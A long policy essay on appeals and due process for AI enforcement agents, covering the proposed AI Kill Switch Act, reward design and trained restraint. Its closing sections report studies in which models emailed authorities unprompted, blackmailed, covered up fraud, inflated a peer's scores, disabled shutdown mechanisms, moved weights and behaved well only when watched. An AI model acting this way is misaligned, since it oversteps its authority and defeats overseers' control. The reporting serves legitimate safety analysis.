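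Reviewers differ in their independence and in what evidence they see. A platform that reviews its own decisions may be reluctant to admit mistakes, or may reverse doubtful decisions freely because that takes less effort than defending them. An outside body may receive evidence that the original decision-maker lacked. If the hospital group sends the regulator a licence in its parent company's name, the regulator can see that suspending the medical site was wrongful, even if the agent's inference was reasonable at the time. A reviewer who sees only the agent's file will probably uphold the suspension.

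A regulator could learn far more by having investigators re-examine a random sample of actions that nobody appealed. If they found 30 wrongful actions among 1,000, the true share would probably be between 2% and 4%, or 220,000 to 440,000 of 11 million bans. The estimate would still depend on the investigators' judgment, but its range would be much narrower than 0.37% to 97%.

### Account suspensions that nobody could check

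Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent dispute bodies certified under the DSA. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 gives an overturn rate of 59% for the nearly 3,000 cases in which its staff could examine the content. This rate combines possible wrongful actions, where the centre disagreed with 52% of decisions to remove a post, and possible misses, where it disagreed with 63% of decisions to leave up a reported post.

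Suspended accounts became the centre's most common type of dispute. Users sent more than 14,000 requests about them, of which more than 5,000 fell within the centre's remit. To check a suspension, the centre needs the post that triggered it, which the platforms usually did not provide. They sometimes said they could not find the post, or sent only the short description from the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre reached a decision on the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases and overturned about 35% of those.

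That 35% is very weak evidence about the other eligible suspensions. The wrongful share of all 5,000 suspensions could be anywhere from about 1%, if the platforms were right in every unexamined case, to about 98%, if they were wrong in every one. The examined cases were also not a random sample, because the platforms determined which ones the centre could see.

When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It did this in 7,378 cases, 72% of all its decisions. If these default decisions count as reversals, users won 88% of the time. But the centre's decisions are not binding, and it rarely learns whether a platform has followed them. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about posts that platforms had left up, and the centre knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

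The system can work when a platform cooperates. In March 2025 a Romanian user contested TikTok's suspension of an account for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the centre found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike from the account. But the post took at least a month to arrive, and the centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision. A hospital whose dose checker was disabled would replace it long before then.

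### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The AI Kill Switch Act, the most detailed American proposal for ordering AI systems to stop, includes a limited appeal. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to move it out of committee and pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

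The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that offers others an AI system if training the system used more than $100 million of computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Act would not cover the medical site, but it might cover the company whose model the site uses.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, if the Homeland Security Secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred". The bill does not say how strong the evidence must be, so a Secretary who was 55% sure could make this determination.

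The definition of an incident is also broad. It includes conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing a capability or intention from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last of these could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill does not require the incident to have been catastrophic. The definition excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast noted that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced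 the bill, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model.

One fixed standard of proof would be a mistake, because slowing a model down requires less certainty than shutting it off, but the bill could set a different standard for each measure. It already uses the phrase "evidence of a credible risk" when describing the systems of graduated responses that companies might have to build, but the clause on emergency orders has no equivalent.

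An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which covers its seriousness and urgency but not its certainty. The department can order a company to stop a model from answering, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. When writing its rules, the department must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup. It must consider the risk to critical infrastructure too. But it can order a shutdown without first showing that a milder step would fail.

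**Preservation and notice.** The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of its operation. This means the company could restart the model later, even after a full shutdown, and it protects evidence that could clear the company. The bill does not require the government to preserve its own evidence or show it to the company. The company must tell users how the order affects them where practicable, and the department must report its determination to Congress, but the bill does not entitle the company to a statement of reasons.

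The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the silence counts as a refusal. Keeping the order in force makes sense if the model is dangerous, since otherwise any company could delay a shutdown by filing a petition. The 48-hour limit is harder to defend, because the model would stay off while the company waited to file, so a late petition would mostly hurt the company itself.

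Treating silence as refusal prevents the department from keeping a company waiting indefinitely. But it lets the Secretary reject a petition without reading it, and leaves a court with no explanation to examine. Appeals Centre Europe has the opposite rule, and a platform that doesn't respond loses, but the platform can ignore the result.

The company has 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The text does not appear to require the company to petition the Secretary first. It sets no deadline for the court. It also sets no standard of review, so the court would probably apply the general rule that an agency's decision must not be arbitrary. The court could probably suspend the order while it considered the case.

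The order has no expiry date, and the bill provides no compensation and no procedure for restarting a model after a successful appeal. The bill requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing before the department can fine a company, usually up to $2 million a day, but it requires no hearing before a shutdown. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose about $1.4 million a day in revenue while the model was shut down.

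### What due process would require

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents the government from taking someone's property without a fair procedure. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what a fair procedure includes. A court considers the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

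George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, after obtaining a questionnaire from him and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, officials wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended, gave their reasons and invited him to send more information. He disagreed in writing, and they stopped the payments. Eldridge argued that he was entitled to a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the benefits did not depend on financial need, the decision rested mainly on written medical reports, and a worker who won a later appeal would receive back pay. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and were all sleeping in one bed.

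The parties in that case also disagreed about how often decisions were overturned. Their figures ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on what they counted. The Court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because people who appealed could submit new evidence.

The second factor resembles a calculation that an enforcement agent could make. At the hospital site, a wrongful suspension does 9 units of harm and a correct one prevents 1. If the agent is 92% sure of a violation, the expected harm from wrongly suspending the site immediately is 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 units. If waiting a day to hear from the hospital would expose three-quarters of such mistakes, it would prevent 0.54 units of that harm. If a violator's harm builds up evenly over 30 days, the delay would allow 0.92/30, or about 0.03 units, so the hearing would prevent about 18 times as much expected harm as it allowed. Even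 if half the violator's harm came on the first day, the delay would allow 0.46 units, slightly less than the hearing would prevent.

Under the first factor, the stakes of the AI Kill Switch Act are high because a shutdown could stop a company's main product and the services built on it. Eldridge's loss was easier to accept because he could receive back pay, but the bill provides no similar compensation.

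The risk of error depends on the kind of incident. It is usually easy to establish whether ten people died, but deciding whether a model concealed an intention from a monitor requires interpretation. The company's engineers have most of the relevant records, so even a short hearing could correct many mistakes. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court approved written procedures partly because doctors' reports left less room for disputes about credibility, whereas claims about a model's intentions leave plenty of room for such disputes.

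The government's interest in speed is very strong while an incident is ongoing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food it considered spoiled before hearing from the owner, who could sue afterward. An order to stop a model that was attacking hospitals would probably be constitutional for similar reasons. But the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and if the department learns of one two weeks after it ended, it can hardly argue that it had no time to contact the company. Hearings would also add little to the department's workload, because few companies earn enough from one AI system to fall under the bill, whereas the disability programme had 3.7 million recipients.

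When the government acts first, a neutral person should examine the case soon afterward. According to EBSCO's *Procedural due process*, *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) allows an enforcement agency to make the first decision if a neutral adjudicator can later reconsider all the facts and legal questions. A Secretary who reviews their own order is not neutral. The appeals court would be neutral, but such courts normally examine an agency's record and do not question witnesses. The bill would therefore be much stronger if an independent judge heard evidence within days of the order.

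In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Later that month a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, which probably violated due process, and that officials had not considered less intrusive measures as Congress required. The government contested the claims. On July 30 Lin heard arguments about a final ruling, Lawfare reported. The designation did not shut down a model, but the March ruling suggests that courts will expect officials to hear from an AI company before they penalise it, at least when there is no emergency.

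Due process sets only a minimum, and it binds governments, not private companies. An AI company that bans a customer owes whatever its contract and ordinary law require. Courts also have to judge a procedure partly by how it is supposed to work. Kubitschek's *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* reconsidered the ruling twelve years later because of problems in the agency's practice. An appeal can look adequate in a statute and still fail because the reviewer never receives the evidence, as happened in the suspension disputes.

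### Reasons and evidence

The notice should give the operator the agent's evidence and confidence for each of the five findings, from the act itself to the absence of permission, so that the operator can find and correct a mistake. For example, if the hospital group learns that the agent searched for six company names in Friday's copy of the register and found no licence, it can reply that the licence is held under a seventh name. A notice stating only that the medical site "violated the licensing law" would not show the group which error to correct.

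The DSA shows how a duty to give reasons can become a formality. Platforms must record a statement of reasons for each decision in a public database. Earlier research cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that the statements mostly cited a breach of the platform's terms of service without identifying the exact provision. An enforcement agent could write much more detailed reasons in a second, but they could still be wrong. Each reason should therefore refer to a stored record that the operator can inspect, such as a search result or a reply from the site.

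Detailed reasons also help violators, because an operator who learns which test questions exposed its model can train the next version to answer them differently. The regulator can usually limit this by disclosing what it found at the site while withholding the tests it plans to use elsewhere. If a secret test is the main evidence, a reviewer with access to it should check the result, and the operator should at least learn what the test was meant to show.

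When the regulator acts, it should save the exact version of the agent and everything the agent read, as it would for a court case, and record the names of any officials who approved the action. The hosting company should preserve the model and its logs, which may contain patients' questions. Those questions should stay sealed unless the appeal depends on them, and the company should delete its copies when the case ends.

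The appeal process also needs a rule for which side loses if the evidence goes missing. The regulator chose to act and controls its own file, so if it cannot produce the file by the deadline, the site should come back online. A violator would occasionally benefit from a clerical error, but the regulator could investigate again and bring a properly documented case. Automatic restoration would be too dangerous for a system that might cause mass casualties, so a senior official could extend the shutdown for a short, fixed period by signing a statement that explains both the danger and the missing evidence.

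### A reviewer that does not share the agent's model

Regulators will be tempted to automate appeals because there will be so many. At 20 minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in six months would take about 133,000 hours to review, which is full-time work for roughly 150 people over the same period. Another copy of the agent would be the cheapest reviewer, but it would probably misread the register in the same way.

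Having a copy of the agent review appeals would also make the agent look better. Suppose operators appeal 1,000 suspensions, of which 300 were wrongful. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of the wrongful ones and mistakenly reverses 5% of the others will reverse 240 + 35 = 275, an overturn rate of 27.5%. A copy of the agent that catches only 10% of the wrongful ones and mistakenly reverses 1% of the others will reverse 30 + 7 = 37, a rate of 3.7%. Officials who judged the agent by its overturn rate would prefer to have the copy review appeals, although this would leave 270 lawful services offline instead of 60.

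Using a different model for the review is not enough if both models rely on the same faulty file. The reviewer should be able to phone the hospital, ask the licensing office for its current records and question the regulator's staff. It should decide the case afresh, without presuming that the agent was right. It should not report to officials whose performance is judged by the number of violators they stop.

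Software can still safely handle much of the appeals process if it may grant appeals but not refuse them. If an operator submits a licence number and the licensing office confirms that the licence covers the site, a program can order restoration within minutes. A person would handle every case that the program could not grant. Violators would try to use stolen licence numbers, so the program should contact the licence holder to confirm the match, using details already on file. The regulator could also pause a wrongly restored site again, provided that it had kept its evidence.

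The appeal decision has to bind both the regulator and the hosting company. Otherwise the hospital could win its appeal and still be offline. Users of Appeals Centre Europe face this risk because platforms can reject its decisions.

### Deadlines that fit the harm

An appeal that takes a week may be quick enough for a hobbyist's vitamin site, but too slow for a hospital that uses a dose checker every hour. A single deadline would be too long for some operators or too short to review other operators' appeals carefully. The regulator could set a separate deadline for each class of service when it publishes the values of W and M.

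Within each queue, reviewers should weigh the expected loss from waiting, not just an appeal's chance of success. Suppose the hospital's suspension has a 5% chance of being wrongful and, if wrongful, causes a loss of 90 units a day. The expected loss from waiting is 4.5 units a day. If the hobbyist's suspension has a 30% chance of being wrongful but would cause a loss of only 2 units a day, the expected loss is 0.6 units a day. A reviewer should take the hospital's case first, even though the hobbyist is six times as likely to be right.

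The operator's deadline should be longer than the reviewer's. A large AI company has lawyers available at any hour, but a clinic that receives a notice on Friday evening may not open it until Monday, when a 48-hour limit would already have passed. As long as the suspension stays in force, the regulator loses little by accepting a late appeal. It needs a final date because it can't store evidence forever, but that date could reasonably be months away.

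A reviewer who cannot decide quickly can still reduce the damage by restoring part of the service. The medical site could reopen only to the hospital's staff, or answer questions only about adults. The reviewer would need a reason for choosing a particular restriction. If the main concern is that parents are receiving dangerous advice, reopening the site only to nurses is a sensible compromise, but it would not help if the model were also giving nurses wrong doses.

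### Restoration and compensation

A favourable decision does not by itself restore the service. After Microsoft began returning No-IP's domains, some customers still had to wait for access. Restoring the medical site may involve restarting the model, reconnecting its address and reinstating the operator's account with the hosting company. Other companies may have added the site to their own blocklists after reading about the suspension, so the regulator should tell everyone who received the original finding that it was wrong. It should also remove the violation from the operator's record, because the agent might otherwise treat the old suspension as evidence when it next examines the site.

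The regulator should then look for the cause of the mistake. If the agent suspended the hospital because it failed to connect the site with its parent company's licence, it may have done the same to dozens of others. Someone should reopen those cases whether or not the operators have appealed. Only about 3.5% of people appeal, so if 100 operators suffered the same error and appealed at that rate, three or four would get their services back and the rest would stay offline.

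Restoration doesn't return the income an operator lost, or undo the harm to a patient who received the wrong dose while the checker was down. Damages are hard to obtain from the US federal government because American law bars most suits over officials' discretionary decisions. A legislature that authorised an enforcement agent could also create a compensation scheme. A fixed daily payment for each class of service would suit small operators, who may find it too expensive to prove their exact losses. Larger operators could claim documented losses up to a limit.

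Compensation also makes the government notice the cost of wrongful actions, but it can distort decisions if the regulator pays it from its own funds. The regulator would then save money by never suspending anyone, because it would pay for every wrongful suspension and earn nothing for the harm it prevented. Paying from a general fund would avoid this, and publishing the total each year would still put pressure on officials to improve the agent. An operator that concealed its licence or ignored the regulator's letters should receive less, since it could have prevented some of the loss.

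Bystanders harmed by a shutdown deserve compensation even when the agent was right about the target. For example, a clinic that loses access to its appointment book because it shared a server with an unlicensed model has broken no rule. If only wrongly suspended operators could claim compensation, the regulator would have no financial reason to check what else was on a server before the agent disabled it.

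### Who may appeal

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives the order may petition the Secretary or ask the court to review it. A hospital that built its dose checker on the company's model would receive notice, if practicable, but could not contest the order. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes continuity as a concern for businesses that depend on such models.

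The Constitution probably would not help the hospital. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a nursing home's residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's authority to provide care at public expense, even though they might have to move. The Court treated their loss as an indirect result of action against the home. Users of a suspended model are in a similar position, so they would usually need legislation to give them a right of appeal.

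There is a good case for giving users of a disabled system their own right of appeal. The operator may not appeal at all, perhaps because it has gone bankrupt or has decided that a small service is not worth the legal fees. Its interests may also differ from its users'. An AI company might accept a month's shutdown in return for a lower fine, while a hospital that relies on the system would much prefer that the company pay the higher fine and keep the system running.

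Users often cannot contest the finding of a violation. A nurse who uses a web-based dose checker, for example, has no way of knowing whether the model behind it is licensed, but does know what happens on the ward when it stops. Users should therefore be able to challenge the scope and timing of the order, and to ask for a backup or a few days' notice. The operator could challenge any part of the order, including the finding of a violation, and so could the owner of a server that the agent had linked to the wrong operator.

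Opening appeals to every user could overwhelm the reviewers. A popular chatbot has millions of users, and an operator trying to obstruct the regulator could urge them all to object. Reviewers could instead hear one representative for each group of users with similar interests, such as hospitals, or disabled people who rely on the service to communicate. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets organisations bring disputes on users' behalf, and some have brought hundreds for people who might never have complained.

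People harmed by a target also need a way to object when the agent decides to leave it alone. If a parent reports that the medical site recommended ten times the safe dose and the agent closes the case, someone should be able to review that decision. Appeals Centre Europe overturned platforms' decisions to leave posts up more often than their decisions to remove them. If only operators could appeal, reviewers would correct wrongful actions but never failures to act, and officials who wanted fewer reversals could get them by making the agent too cautious.

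## Training an agent to hold back when evidence is weak

Suppose the regulator trains its agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many practice cases and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the agent earns one point for each unlicensed site it suspends and loses nothing for suspending a lawful one, it gains on average from a suspension even when the probability of a violation is only 2%. After enough practice, it would suspend almost every site it examined. Deducting a point for each wrongful suspension would only partly fix this, because the agent would still gain on average from suspending a site whenever the probability of a violation was above 50%, far below the 90% threshold for the hospital group's dose checker.

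### A reward that makes guessing unprofitable

The penalty has to depend on the threshold. Let the agent earn 1 point for a correct action and 0 for abstaining, which means leaving the target alone or referring the case to a person. If it loses λ points for a wrongful action and p is the probability of a violation, the expected reward for acting is

p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive when p > λ/(1 + λ). Setting λ/(1 + λ) equal to the threshold t and solving for λ gives the penalty:

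λ = t/(1 − t)

At the hospital's threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9. Deleting the model at an ordinary site required about 97.5% certainty, which makes the penalty 39 (0.975/0.025), so one wrongful deletion cancels the reward for 39 correct ones. Over 100 deletions, an agent that was right 95% of the time would lose 100 points (95 − 5 × 39), while one that was right 98% of the time would gain 20.

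If the threshold is W/(W + M), the penalty is W/M, so officials who have published those costs for a class of service have already set the penalty. The reward also reflects misses, even though abstaining scores zero, because an agent that leaves a violator alone forgoes the point it would have earned by disabling it. Deducting a point for each miss and awarding nothing for correct actions would produce the same threshold.

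This way of handling doubt dates back to at least 1957, when the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one instead of guessing. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a character if the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold set by the penalties for rejections and errors. If the penalty is 1 for a rejection and 40 for an error, the machine should guess only when it is at least 1 − 1/40 = 97.5% sure. The deletion reward has the same penalties, since abstaining scores 1 point less than acting correctly and acting wrongly scores 40 points less.

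Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests mark answers right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a mistake would lose it t/(1 − t) points. Some national exams have penalised wrong answers similarly. They note that without a stated target, no single model will be best for every penalty. The regulator's agent would need a stated target too, because its threshold might be 5.3% for pausing an ordinary site, 90% for suspending a hospital's dose checker and 97.5% for deleting anything.

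### Models that ignore the threshold

A model might not follow the threshold in its instructions. In an earlier experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model with randomly chosen targets and the t/(1 − t) penalty, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in a widely used training algorithm.

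The algorithm has the model attempt each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and the other four abstain. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so each wrong attempt scores −1 and each abstention +1. With a penalty of 39, the average is −19.5 and the standard deviation is 19.5, so the scores are the same. In a group like this, the division removes the difference between a 90% threshold and a 97.5% one. Groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of that difference, but they were rare.

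When He and colleagues removed the division, a few cases with targets close to 1 carried such large penalties that they dominated training and made it unstable. Multiplying every reward by 1 − t shrinks these penalties without moving the threshold. At 97.5%, a correct action then earns 0.025 and a wrongful one loses 0.975, which is still a ratio of 39. But when He and colleagues applied this scaling in full from the start, the model failed to learn the difference between targets, so they phased it in during training.

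With these changes, a small model with 4 billion parameters did respond to the target. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it declined from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the rest from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The model fell furthest short on questions about obscure facts and met its targets on school mathematics. He and colleagues did not train it on targets above 0.90, but on competition mathematics it continued to respond to targets up to 0.95.

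The regulator could instead have the agent report its confidence and let a separate program compare that figure with the threshold. He and colleagues tested such a method too. With their larger model, it missed the targets by more than their own method did, and with the smaller one the comparison was mixed. The confidence figures came only in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse to tell 97% from 98%. Even so, a separate program has a practical advantage for enforcement, because officials can record each confidence figure and later check it against what investigators found.

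Without special training, models differ greatly in how readily they act. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or reviewers considered a comment toxic. Each model received a statistic showing how accurate a prediction was likely to be, predicted the decision, and then either acted on its prediction or referred the case to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the accuracy was above about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, needed about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B tended to refer cases even at the highest accuracies. A regulator that replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change its enforcement policy.

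Instructions helped some models more than others. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as a referral, its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%. The share rose to 79% when the model could also reason at length first. Training the model on worked examples of how to weigh errors against referrals raised the share to 100%, even for film recommendations, which the training had left out. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy statistic, the trained model generated a made-up figure, and the share fell to about 84%. An enforcement agent would usually lack such a statistic too, because nobody can give it the probability that a particular site is unlicensed.

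Models may also use a low confidence threshold when they aren't given one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B usually declined to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. When given a threshold, it put too little weight on its own confidence relative to the threshold and was somewhat too cautious.

### When the trainer does not know the truth

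The reward works only if someone knows whether each action was correct. Outside a simulation, the trainer would probably learn of most mistakes through appeals, and only about 3.5% of Anthropic's account bans were appealed. Suppose one wrongful deletion in ten comes to light and the trainer scores the other nine as correct. The average penalty for a wrongful deletion is then 0.1 × 39 − 0.9 × 1 = 3 points, so the agent learns to delete at 75% certainty instead of 97.5%. A penalty of 399 would restore the right threshold, but the trainer would need to know what share of mistakes goes unnoticed to calculate it.

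The agent might also learn which operators seldom complain. If large hospital groups appeal and small clinics don't, wrongful actions against clinics will look like successes, and the agent will require less evidence before disabling their AI systems. The trainer can avoid this by using only cases that investigators have fully checked, including some that nobody appealed. Checking each case takes a lot of work, so there will be fewer cases to train on.

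Using the model's own confidence in place of the correct answers takes less work. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes recording the probability a model assigned to each of its answers, then training it to say "I'm not sure" whenever that probability was low. In the models tested, a correct answer had a higher probability than an incorrect one between 73% and 86% of the time, so the method can teach a model to hold back when its confidence is already low. It can't correct mistakes the model makes confidently, so it wouldn't help if an outdated register left an agent sure that the hospital was unlicensed.

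The agent also learns slowly from rare mistakes. With a penalty of 39, the average reward per deletion is −0.2 if the agent is right 97% of the time and +0.2 if it is right 98% of the time. Because each deletion scores either +1 or −39, it takes roughly 4,000 similar cases to distinguish either average from zero. An unusual group, such as hospitals licensed through a parent company, may appear only a few dozen times in training. The trainer could add more lawful lookalikes, but this would change the base rate, and someone would have to correct the agent's probabilities before using it on real sites.

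### Reporting wrongdoing that may not have happened

Tests of whistleblowing are the closest available evidence on how a language model behaves when it can take drastic action against a suspected wrongdoer. Anthropic reported such tests in the May 2025 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4. The scenarios involved egregious wrongdoing by the model's users, gave the model command-line access and included an instruction such as "take initiative". The model frequently locked users out of systems or emailed the press and law enforcement.

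In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company and found documents showing executives planning to hide 55 serious adverse events from a clinical trial. The simulated user had asked only a loosely related question. Before the user could step in, the model emailed two federal offices and copied a third and the news organisation ProPublica. Its instructions were to act boldly and follow its conscience.

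The documents looked convincing, but the model had not established that they were genuine. Anthropic warned that such reporting could go wrong if users gave a model incomplete or misleading information. It also ran a classifier on 414 transcripts of automated audits to count surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. The classifier found 58 for Claude Opus 4 (14%), 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. These counts include actions other than whistleblowing, and many of the audits deliberately provoked bad behaviour, so the counts do not show how often the models act this way in ordinary use.

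A later study by Anthropic varied the evidence and the instructions using Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated settings. The tested model had a routine task at a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and there were signs of wrongdoing deep in the files. A judge model scored attempts to report it on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8, with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro just below it and GPT-5 at about 0.25. Scores fell most when the instructions did not give the model freedom to act on its own, and also fell when the organisation's leaders were not complicit.

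Models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests they may have been responding more to a familiar story pattern than to any harm. This is a serious fault in an enforcement agent, because an innocent hospital's file may also read like a story about a cover-up, with a missing licence, an evasive employee and a worried email. An enforcement agent would also have explicit authority to act, and these models reported most when they had such authority.

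Anthropic later found low overall rates of undesirable behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5, but this does not show how often the model would report an innocent organisation. A test that measures this has to specify when reporting is right, and some tests have not done so. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that OpenAI and the research group Apollo tested whether models would secretly report illegal activity to Chinese or American authorities, but did not state what the appropriate behaviour was. In the paper's own tests, which concern the opposite failure, some agents covered up fraud and violent crime when their company's interests conflicted with the law.

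### What developers' specifications say about drastic action

Developers have begun to publish guidance on how their models should behave in such situations. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss Claude's constitution, a 20,000-word account of the model's values and character that Anthropic uses in training. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should raise concerns, ask for authorisation or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. For now, it should rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic does not consider Claude's judgment good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, also bars models from adopting whistleblowing or vigilantism as goals of their own.

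These rules mostly concern models that nobody has asked to enforce anything. The regulator's agent would have a mandate, so suspending a site would not be unilateral in the same sense. But the reasons for caution would still apply, because a mandate permits the agent to act on its conclusions but does not make them more accurate. Anthropic's Petri study notes that current models often see only a limited or skewed part of a situation and misunderstand some of what they see.

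The mandate should therefore list what the agent may do, and the agent should treat anything else as unauthorised. An agent authorised only to ask a hosting company to suspend the medical site may not email the hospital's patients or a newspaper, however strong its evidence. Responsibility for any harm from such messages would also be hard to assign. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that the law has yet to settle who is liable for a wrongful report by a machine.

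### Whether trained restraint carries over to new settings

The regulator can't train its agent on every kind of site the agent will encounter, so restraint learned on medical sites has to carry over to banks and schools. The closest experiments, in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concern a different kind of restraint. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

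Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas, similar to those in the test, in which the AI behaved well. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice had the same effect with a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test results without reducing misconduct in separate audits.

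For the regulator, this suggests that thousands of examples of the agent leaving lawful sites alone may not be enough. The examples should also explain, for instance, why a gap in the register is weak evidence when many hospitals hold licences through a parent company. The agent could also practise by advising a human inspector whether to close a site. But blackmail is wrong whatever the evidence, so these experiments do not show whether a model can learn to require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

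Kutasov and colleagues found that the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so an agency that renamed the model for enforcement work might weaken its trained restraint. They also say that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning and would not necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. Explaining the value of evidence to an agent may achieve little if its later training rewards it for every takedown.

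Earlier training documents can also affect what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

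The two accounts can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training transferred poorly. Their successes came from a few carefully revised datasets and were measured on a limited set of tests, mainly with smaller models. Lindsey describes a broader range of training and behaviour. Good transfer therefore seems possible but unusual, and a regulator should assume that its agent's restraint will not transfer to a new kind of service until someone has tested it there.

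### Holding back for the wrong reason

An agent can also hold back too much. With a penalty of 39, an agent that is right 90% of the time early in its training loses an average of 3 points each time it acts. Never acting scores zero, so the agent may learn never to act. It would then get no more practice at telling violators from lawful sites. The trainer can reduce this risk by starting with a smaller penalty and raising it as the agent improves. Training should also include clear violations, so that an agent that never acts scores worse than one that acts well.

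An agent might also spare a target because the target is another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in which completing an assigned task would cause another model to be shut down. The instructions described past interactions with that model but did not ask the tested models to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, in up to 99% of trials in the most extreme case. According to Fortune (April 1, 2026), they inflated its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, edited files to disable the shutdown mechanism or moved its weights to another server. Some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching, which makes the problem harder to audit.

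There is disagreement about what causes this. According to a second article in Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models might also be imitating human loyalty in their training data. Later tests of four models replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired. There was no significant difference in how strongly the models protected the two, which counts against a special loyalty to AI, at least in those models. A description of a trusted colleague may simply prompt a loyal response. Models did protect cooperative peers more often, but this explanation accounts less well for their protecting some peers they recognised as uncooperative.

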